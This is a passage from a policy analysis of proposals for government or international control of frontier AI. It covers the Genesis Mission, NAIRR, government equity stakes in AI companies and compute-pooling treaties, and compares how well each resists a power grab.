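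Under Trump's order, the president's appointees decide who may use the platform and for what. The energy secretary runs it and may put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. The secretary and the president's science adviser, working with other agencies, choose the scientific problems. The secretary also writes the procedures for vetting users, which must meet the "highest standards". An annual report goes to the president. The order has no end date, creates no outside overseer and offers no appeal to researchers who fail the vetting, although Congress still controls the money.

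This is normal for most science, since funding agencies often choose topics and check who uses their machines. It would matter more if Genesis became the only place where academics could get frontier compute. In July, the White House described 18 research challenges, from childhood cancer to designing nuclear weapon components. None was about testing how dangerous frontier AI models are. Students on a new doctoral fellowship must also do research that supports the challenges, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026).

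Researchers who want to work on something else need other funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

The National AI Research Resource gives academics more freedom. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024 with other agencies and private partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run the resource. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators.

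Applicants to the NAIRR pilot had to work in the United States but usually did not need to be citizens, according to Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. They submitted a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assessed. A committee with a representative from every organisation supplying resources then matched successful projects to machines. Projects lasted up to 12 months, and researchers had to share their results openly.

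These terms suited people who might contradict the government. Suggested uses included testing existing models for capabilities and security, and applicants who wanted only government-funded machines could ask to stay hidden from the companies. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profit organisations, public bodies and some small companies as eligible for the pilot, but not political parties. NSF says the new centre will take over "appropriate functions" from the pilot, so some terms may change. The centre's deputy director has described it as aligned with the Genesis Mission.

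The pilot's bigger weakness is its limited computing power. In September 2025 its most advanced government-funded chips were 1,360 Nvidia H100s and related processors, spread over five machines. A frontier training run uses far more, so academics could study finished models but had little chance of training one at the frontier. They also depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models, but Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud contributions were paused.

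If the government merged the AI companies into one project, it would control both the academic machines and the models that academics most need to examine. A university can currently turn to another company if one refuses access, or to a company if the government refuses. After a merger, it might have no alternative to the government.

### One project or several

Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing, free up money for safety research and protect model weights better. In a separate essay, Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also question the benefits. An American project might end the race between American companies but speed up the race with China. It might have better security, but it would give foreign spies one very valuable target.

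Supporters can reply that competition may not last. Forethought itself expects rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers. If one company pulled far enough ahead, its chief executive could have the same exclusive access as the head of a government project, with less supervision from Congress. The realistic choice would then be between a public monopoly and a private one, and the public one might well be safer.

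Separate companies are also a weaker check if they all depend on the same government, and little better than a single company if they all do what the same official wants. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI agreed to limit its release when officials asked. Still, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, and a department inside a government project could not have taken that dispute to court.

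The choice between one project and several depends heavily on how one weighs the risk of theft or an uncontrollable AI against the risk of a power grab, and nobody can measure either well. But the government could get part of the benefit of a single project without merging the companies, by helping them guard their weights and requiring them all to stop at the same danger thresholds. Exclusive access is much harder to avoid with only one project, which favours keeping several developers unless common rules have clearly failed.

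The table compares the two sets of safeguards with Trump's order on the Genesis Mission. It omits Aschenbrenner because he mostly predicted a project and did not write rules for one.

| Test | Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | Forethought's coup-proof plans | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Ignores how the government would choose and treat companies | Answers for the use of AI, with a ban on partisan purposes; ignores the choice of companies | Takes over no company; leaves the rules for vetting users to later |
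| Due process | Answers for staff with safety concerns; ignores owners | Ignores | Ignores: it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court |
| Time limit | Leaves to later: leaders should plan for the period after AGI, but there is no end date | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rival oversight | Answers in part, with a board that judges only technical safety | Answers, with legislators, courts and allied countries | Ignores, apart from Congress's control of the money |
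| Opposition and academic access | Leaves to later, along with concentrated power in general | Answers, with access for several groups, including academics | Answers in part: universities have access for approved work; ignores opposition parties |

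## Public ownership and government stakes in AI companies

A government can direct an AI company without owning any of it, and even a large stake doesn't necessarily mean that the government directs the company. Judging a proposal for public ownership therefore requires knowing both how many shares the government would hold and who would vote them.

### Owning and directing

The American government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Forkast, a news site, describes the stake as passive and non-voting. The government is now Intel's largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, but Intel's managers still run the company.

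The US government typically owns no shares in arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, but it still has considerable say over what they do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the sources of this influence: the government is the companies' main customer, decides who may see secrets, restricts what they share with foreigners, places its own staff in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. In June 2026, it forced two of Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, though it owned neither company.

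At OpenAI, voting power is not proportional to ownership. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has 26% of the equity, Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors have the rest. But the Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026). It also has sole authority over safety and security decisions. A 5% stake in the ordinary shares would therefore not let a government direct OpenAI, but the power to choose the Foundation's directors would, even if the government owned no shares.

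### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman, a national security journalist, first made the case in a column for the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October and reprinted it on 2 November because many readers had mistaken it for a call for a bailout.

Ackerman argues that a few executives control a weapon of mass destruction. Some of their own staff also see a grave danger. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Outsiders can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to raise the companies' value. Ackerman thinks the executives are either gambling with people's lives or committing fraud, and that they should lose control in both cases,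 which he calls a question of sovereignty.

Ackerman's evidence is weaker where he treats a bill drafted by Anthropic as permission to harm up to 50 people. The bill would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release in advance would not by itself make smaller harms lawful.

Ackerman wants the people to win, and hopes that a resurgent American left will take up nationalisation. However, he proposes using the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president, who in November 2026 was Donald Trump. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State", and a seizure under a defence law would probably tie the two more closely. Control would then pass to whoever won the next presidential election, so his supporters would have to be comfortable with either party running the companies.

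The seizure in Ackerman's plan would need a new law, because the act no longer lets the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026).

### Thierer's case for private ownership

Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. (Cheng and Katzke used the second term for a gradual build-up of government powers.)

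Thierer mainly argues that competition reveals which ideas work, because many firms try different things and some of them fail. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses had value. He also argues that state control of communications technology has endangered free speech as well as innovation. The Navy's attempt to monopolise American radio fits his argument, since it came shortly before radio became a way to reach voters. He prefers to deal with AI's risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

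Under Thierer's approach, managers and shareholders would keep governing the companies. This would survive a change of government better than Ackerman's arrangement, because a new president wouldn't inherit the companies. But it doesn't address Ackerman's complaint that nobody elected the people in charge. Private ownership also offers less protection from the government than it seems to, since Anthropic was privately owned throughout 2026 and officials still banned its products and took its models offline. General rules would help only if officials used them instead of orders aimed at one company.

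### The nationalisation clause in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would create an Energy Department programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The programme would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". Artificial superintelligence here means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might be able to escape human control.

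Under the clause, officials would only propose options, and Congress would still have to pass a law before the government could take over a company.

More immediately, the bill would let the energy secretary demand a developer's code, training data and model weights whenever the programme needed them. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the bill does not require the energy department to return or delete the weights, so a single department could keep copies of the most capable American models after the programme ended.

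The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The equity talks of June and July 2026

Sam Altman offered the Trump administration a share of OpenAI in 2025, according to Semafor. In April 2026, OpenAI described a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold donated shares and pay the returns directly to citizens.

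Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory version in June. His bill would give the government half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, through a one-time tax paid in stock, Roll Call (2026) reported. Trump preferred voluntary stakes. He said that month that he wanted to "create almost a partnership with the American public" and planned to discuss it with 12 or 15 AI executives, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

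The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted other developers to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join, according to Tom's Hardware, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. Neither side had announced a deal by early December.

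As Axios pointed out, a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release. If blocking one of OpenAI's models cut the company's value by 1%, a 5% stake would lose about $426 million, and it would gain the same amount if blocking a competitor's model raised OpenAI's value by 1%. Equal stakes in every developer would remove much of the reason to favour one of them, but officials would still have a reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

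Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, sees the stake as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The timing somewhat supports this, because the 5% offer became public two days after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI was still waiting to release GPT-5.6 to the public. But Altman first made his offer in 2025, so it can't have begun as a response to those events, though they may have made it harder to withdraw.

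### Intel, US Steel and the Pentagon's shares

By June 2026 the administration had taken or announced stakes in more than 20 companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation. The government has a large financial interest in Intel but little control over it. In US Steel, by contrast, it holds a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, even though the Japanese company Nippon Steel owns the business.

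OpenAI's offer would resemble the Intel stake, except that OpenAI would donate the shares, and the government paid for Intel's with grant money. A golden share in an AI company would be much more worrying. If it covered model releases or the choice of customers, a president could deny a model to critics while owning almost none of the company.

The Defense Department has bought shares too, including 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and a $1 billion stake in a missile business owned by L3Harris. Press thinks these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit authority to make them. Congress did not grant it, and the Pentagon bought shares anyway without stating a clear legal basis.

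One possible basis is section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production. Government lawyers could argue that giving a supplier capital develops production. Press replies that the phrase originally referred to contracts for raw materials, and that Congress put the power to take property in a separate part of the act, which it later repealed. The president must also certify that there is a shortage and notify Congress, which he had not done. Spending above $50 million needs congressional approval unless he waives the requirement, and nobody has disclosed a waiver.

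The Pentagon has also pointed to a fund for strengthening defence suppliers. But in December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from this fund may take, and the list did not include buying shares. Press accepts that the department may have another legal basis. Defense One (2026) reported that Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has also called the legal basis "questionable".

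Courts may never settle the matter, because a company that has received the money has little reason to sue and outsiders usually have no right to. A competitor might be able to sue by arguing that the Pentagon cannot choose fairly between suppliers when it owns part of one. For example, if the Pentagon held shares in OpenAI, another AI developer might sue on those grounds after losing a contract.

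The stakes can also reward allies. The Cato Institute cites a ProPublica report that a White House adviser pushed the Pentagon to seek an equity deal with Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker in which Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm had invested. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would limit the Pentagon's investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Reason (2026) reported that a new account in the bill would pay for stakes of up to $500 million in producers of critical minerals, chemicals or batteries. The account therefore does not appear to cover AI developers.

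### What the government would owe the owners

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. This rule would apply to seized chips and data centres much as it did to railways in wartime.

Model weights are a harder case. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that companies have to protect them mainly as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights, and patents rarely fit either. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment.

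If the government had destroyed all the economic value of the property, the owner would have a strong claim to payment. Otherwise, a court would weigh how much value the owner had lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and how closely the measure resembled an ordinary seizure.

Musser applies these tests to laws that force companies to disclose information, but courts could also use them if officials copied a company's weights. Publishing the weights would end their secrecy, so a court might find a total loss. Giving them to a competitor would resemble the Monsanto case, in which regulators had used one company's data to approve other companies' products. If the government kept a secret copy for its own use, the company could keep selling its model, so it might struggle to prove a large loss. Yet that copy might be all a ruler needed to stay in power. The government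 could also claim an emergency, because courts sometimes let it take property in emergencies without paying.

Requiring compensation protects shareholders and also restrains a president. Buying all of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost $852 billion, which Congress would have to approve. If the president could confiscate companies without paying, as Ackerman wants, the government could ruin a critic at very little cost. Sanders calls his transfer a tax, and courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, but the companies would surely argue that a demand for half their stock is a taking.

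### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's alternative is to leave AGI development to one or more private companies, let people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and have the host government regulate them. That government would also promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them. He considers the current situation a rough version of this model and wants to move closer to it.

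The model spreads power in several ways. The company decides what to build, and the government can block a product it considers unsafe, so neither has full control. Foreign governments can vote their shares. Rich and influential investors would have a personal reason to resist a seizure. Companies could put data centres in several countries. They could also let a group of foreign states jointly switch off data centres in the US if the US government broke its promises, though an American government seems very unlikely to accept this.

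Bostrom argues that ownership of a nationalised American project would be less equal than ownership under this model. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that they owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92.

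This comparison shows how widely the world would share in a project, but not whether anyone could remove an entrenched ruler. American voters can replace a president, while a billion people with one share each may have no influence over a company. Bostrom concedes that wealth would buy influence under his model. Having different classes of shares, which in his example carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, could make this worse. If a company issued 90 shares with one vote, nine with 10 votes and one with 1,000, that last share would carry about 85% of the votes. Bostrom does say that voting rights should ideally be widely spread.

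The most serious objection for a reader worried about entrenchment is that a ruler would not have to seize the company. Bostrom's own account of arms makers describes how a government can direct firms owned by millions of shareholders. Shareholders might resist a seizure that would wipe out their investment, but accept orders that hurt the ruler's opponents and left profits intact. One version of his model would make such control easier, because the government would help a single company buy or suppress its competitors.

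### Who votes the shares, and what happens to a company that refuses

The table covers the three proposals that would leave private investors with a share. Ackerman's plan fails the due-process test because he rejects compensation.

| Test | Sanders's fund | OpenAI's 5% offer | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Passes: a sales threshold selects the companies | Passes only if all developers give the same share and can refuse without penalty | Passes with several companies, but not if the government favours one |
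| Due process | Mixed: Congress would set the tax by law, but owners would get no payment | Passes if the gift is truly voluntary | Passes: it strengthens owners' rights |
| Time limit | Fails: the tax is paid once, but the fund keeps the shares | No reported end date | No end date, though Bostrom sees it as a temporary stage |
| Rival oversight | Weak: the president nominates those who vote the shares | Undecided | Partly passes: foreign states and investors have votes |
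| Opposition and academic access | No guarantee, but separate companies remain | No guarantee, but separate companies remain | Depends on what the companies sell and the government allows |

Sanders's plan is the clearest about who would vote the fund's shares. According to Newsday, a seven-member commission would vote them, with members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that harm the public. But after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a president could probably dismiss its members at will. One person might then control half the votes in most leading AI companies, and that control would pass to the next president. OpenAI could be an exception, because half of its ordinary shares might not be enough to choose its board while the Foundation kept its Class N stock.

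A fund with non-voting shares would pay citizens the same dividends without giving the president any shareholder votes. But it would also lack the power to slow the companies down, which Sanders considers essential.

His bill handles refusal more safely than OpenAI's offer does. Every company above the threshold would owe the same tax, and one that did not pay could argue its case in court. If donations are voluntary, any punishment for refusing would be informal, such as a lost contract or a slow review of a new model. Anthropic had already faced consequences in February for refusing the government. If a fund goes ahead, outsiders could compare how long donors and non-donors wait for permission to release similar models. Consistently longer waits for non-donors would suggest that the donations were not really voluntary.

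## Plans to pool frontier compute internationally

Compute pooling means requiring owners to place their frontier chips in shared or jointly supervised facilities. An American president could not dismiss supervising governments such as China's or Japan's, but could probably dismiss many of the overseers in the American proposals, who would owe their posts to a president. Supervision by rival states could therefore be the strongest form of rival oversight, but only if those states could stop something they objected to.

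### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an international pool for atomic energy in June 1946, while Congress was still debating the domestic monopoly. President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. An earlier American report had suggested spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, it would alarm the others, who would still have plants on theirs.

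Baruch added that countries breaking the rules should face swift punishment, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union objected that the United States would have a majority in any such body. The Security Council had 11 members in 1946, and a decision needed seven votes. Without the veto, the Soviet Union would have needed five votes to block a decision, and it could rely on only two, its own and Poland's. It proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, so it went no further.

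The Soviet objection was correct, though it was also convenient for a government that was already building its own bomb and might have refused any plan. A rival with two votes out of 11 and no veto can observe and object but cannot block a decision. Baruch also had a good reason for removing the veto, since a country caught making bombs could otherwise have vetoed its own punishment. Plans to pool AI compute face the same choice between giving rivals a veto, which lets a country that cheats protect itself, and denying them one, which lets the country with the most allies run the pool.

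### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member governments would order cloud companies to block any training run outside the institution above a suggested limit of 10^24 calculations. Specialised AI for uses such as medical imaging could continue. Members would also stop exporting AI chips and the equipment for making them to countries that had not signed.

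The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and expand them only after proving them safe. It would need extreme security. Researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing protected information. These measures would make the models harder to steal, but they would also make it harder for staff to warn anyone that one government was taking over.

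*Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, says MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule or terms for leaving, the same details that caused trouble for the Baruch Plan. Without them, it is impossible to judge whether MAGIC's members could restrain the most powerful one.

### The draft treaty on monitored chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty, under which the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

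Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and stay privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, with some exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A run above 10^22 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who would both have to be physically present. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore run experiments, but would struggle to train a banned model.

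A government that captured the pool would gain the considerable power to forbid other people's work, but not a frontier model, since nobody would be building one under this treaty. The council might also be able to switch off chips remotely if inspectors could not verify what the chips were being used for.

The two vetoes bring back the problem that worried Baruch. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies to catch the other cheating. A country with credible evidence could act alone and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a data centre. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could presumably veto a finding against itself.

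Other countries could join but would not get a vote. The two founders could choose to add members to the council, and could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. A smaller member would have inspectors on its territory and no say over the rules, which would leave it worse off than the Soviet Union would have been under Baruch's plan.

The treaty has no end date. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack the project.

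### Intelsat and its voting weights

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on an international body that worked. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries created Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite system. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, so the United States started with 60.1%, and it was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

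Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could eventually outvote a united Europe. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The 1964 agreement was temporary, and the permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. So a dominant country did give up its majority on schedule. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make such a promise if its lead in AI were growing.

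Voting shares also understate American influence over early Intelsat. COMSAT, a company the American government had set up, managed the system and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. In an AI pool, one government could likewise choose the main contractor and start the first training run before the other members had any votes.

MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could buy shares and join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission to train a model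 elsewhere using more than 10^27 calculations.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained a frontier model without permission or attacked a member. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

### Could one government capture it?

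Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7% for a major decision. The other founders' 15% would be just enough if all eight agreed. Countries holding the remaining 33% could not block the founders, because blocking takes slightly more than a third.

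But some shares would not carry votes. If decisions depend only on the shares that do, the American 52% of all shares would give at least two-thirds of the vote when voting shares make up 78% or less of the total. The shares reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership.

| Shares that vote | American share of the vote | What the United States needs for a major decision |
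|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52% | Another 14.7% of the shares: all eight other founders, or some of them and later buyers |
| 90%: countries buy all the shares on sale, but the 10% for good standing has no votes | 57.8% | Another 8% of the shares, for example from five founders with equal holdings |
| 78%: as above, but companies buy 12% | 66.7% | Nobody else |
| 67%: only the founders hold voting shares, as they might at the start | 77.6% | Nobody else |

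Under this way of counting, the United States could make every decision alone on the day the project opened. If the two-thirds instead referred to all shares, including those without votes, the United States would need the agreement of all eight other founders at the start. The draft does not specify which count applies. The 1964 Intelsat rule avoided this problem by requiring a fixed percentage from countries other than the United States.

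Forethought describes a further safeguard that would also require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Any four allies could then block the United States, and the Five Eyes intelligence partners would be one country short of the six needed. This rule would prevent anyone from taking control through votes alone, however many shares companies bought. However, it appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan, not in the draft treaty text, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

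Even with the founders' rule, the United States could try to win over five governments that depend on it for defence or trade. It would also control any decision not listed as major. The list covers when to deploy a model but not who may use it inside the project before deployment, so American officials could get the exclusive access that makes a power grab easier.

### The allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies build enormous clusters together. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States leads. The allies would probably have no votes, and Belfield expects the American government to notify or consult the other participants before deciding. The clusters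 would be on American soil, and American security agencies would guard them.

Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but the partnership would get the newest chips first and might eventually buy all of them for a set period. It would sell the chips once it had moved to the next generation, so a company that stayed outside would always be behind. China could not join, because Belfield thinks the risk of theft is too high, but it might receive edited safety results and be allowed to inspect some sites.

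The allies' main protection would be their freedom to leave. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies supply machines, chips and parts that the United States cannot yet replace, and the threat to withhold them could give the allies leverage during negotiations, though less once the clusters were running. Forethought points out that American dependence on these suppliers could end when the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI, and an ally that withdrew after that would leave behind the chips it had helped to buy.

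Belfield considers the partnership less prone to misuse than a private or purely national project. He argues that a leader would struggle to persuade several governments to join a secret or reckless plan, which is plausible for decisions the allies know about. But he accepts that the partnership would concentrate power, and he relies on Congress and the courts to prevent misuse, as they would have to for a project with no foreign partners.

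### A pool with no competitors

All four plans would end or sharply reduce frontier training outside the pool. This is the best protection against a race, because not even a foreign competitor could take advantage of a pause, but the worst protection against capture. If one government took over an American project, foreign developers could still build their own models, examine the project's products and hire people who resigned from it. Nobody outside would have a comparable model if one government took over the only project in the world.

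Hadshar shares some of this concern. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she was wary of putting all AI development in one international institution. She and MacAskill prefer an international body that hires several competing developers. These developers could check one another's models for hidden loyalties, though they would all depend on the same customer.

MIRI proposes that countries monitor chips jointly without changing who owns them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under an international halt and high under an American national project. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour a halt, but the ranking makes sense because a halt would leave no government with a superintelligence to rule with.

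Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers the treaty gives them to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. The reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either condition will see the treaty's powers as the more immediate danger.

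Splitting control of the weights is another way to make capture harder. In MacAskill's plan, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The project could enforce this threshold with secret sharing. It would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five points are compatible with every possible key.

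The method protects stored weights well, but chips have to decrypt a model to run it. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and officials there could try to copy the weights while the model was running. The plan therefore also gives the leaders of all nine founders kill switches for the data centres. One small country could stop a takeover without winning a vote, as long as nobody had disconnected its switch or already copied the weights.

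Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. An American government could then seize less compute, but would still have a working cluster.

A pool could also acquire its powers in stages. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and confidential reports on their most dangerous systems, then add stronger controls as trust grows. Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot cluster, and its members would then decide whether to fund each larger one. Members could stop if an early stage went badly. But Baruch's plan also had stages, and the Soviet Union objected partly because the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. In a staged AI agreement, the country with the most chips would keep its advantage longest,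 so the other members would want their votes and kill switches at the start.

### The plans on the five tests

| Test | MAGIC | MIRI's draft treaty | MacAskill's plan | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Passes: one computing limit for everyone outside | Passes: the limits also bind the two governments in charge | Mixed: one computing limit, but members choose which companies get the work | Weak: partners get the newest chips first |
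| Due process | No procedure | Mixed: countries can raise disputes, but the council judges them, and owners rely on national law | Weak: members vote on who is in good standing, with no appeal | Depends on the terms that partners negotiate |
| Time limit | None | None, but a review every three years | Partial: new terms due within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner | None, but a fresh decision on each cluster |
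| Rival oversight | Unclear without a voting rule | Strong between the two founders, absent for other members | Strong only with the founders' rule | Weak: allies can object or leave |
| Opposition and academic access | Possible remote access for researchers | Existing models stay available, but the treaty restricts AI research | Restricted access to the project's models, with no guarantee for critics | Access in partner countries, directly or through licensed organisations |

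Rival states would do a poor job of protecting each other's domestic opposition. A Chinese inspector would have strong reason to report an illegal American training run, but little reason to care if the US government stopped a newspaper that criticized it from using an existing model. American inspectors in China might be equally indifferent, or might have orders not to endanger the treaty over such a case. MacAskill's draft includes a promise to countries in good standing that AI will not be used to persecute people on their soil, but enforcing the treaty is a major decision that would require a two-thirds vote. Even with an international pool, each country would therefore still need its own courts, legislators and journalists to protect the opposition.

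MIRI's treaty would stop some university work that needs hardly any computing power, because it restricts research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips now would take less than one after three years, and without the research limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MAGIC might let outside researchers use a "compute bank" remotely, but its staff would monitor their work, including any that contradicted the consortium's claims.

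The consequences of refusing to join vary widely. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that stayed out but trained no frontier models would still get shares and some access to AI, while one that trained them without permission would lose all AI-related trade. The allied partnership would leave outsiders free to develop AI with older chips. MAGIC and MIRI's treaty would both cut outsiders off from AI chips altogether, and the treaty would also permit an attack on a country that tried to build superintelligence. The Soviet Union could refuse Baruch's plan and go on building its bomb, but few countries could refuse to join a pool that controlled the world's chips. Widespread membership would therefore be weak evidence that countries trusted the people running the pool.

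## Whether time limits and outside oversight restrain emergency powers

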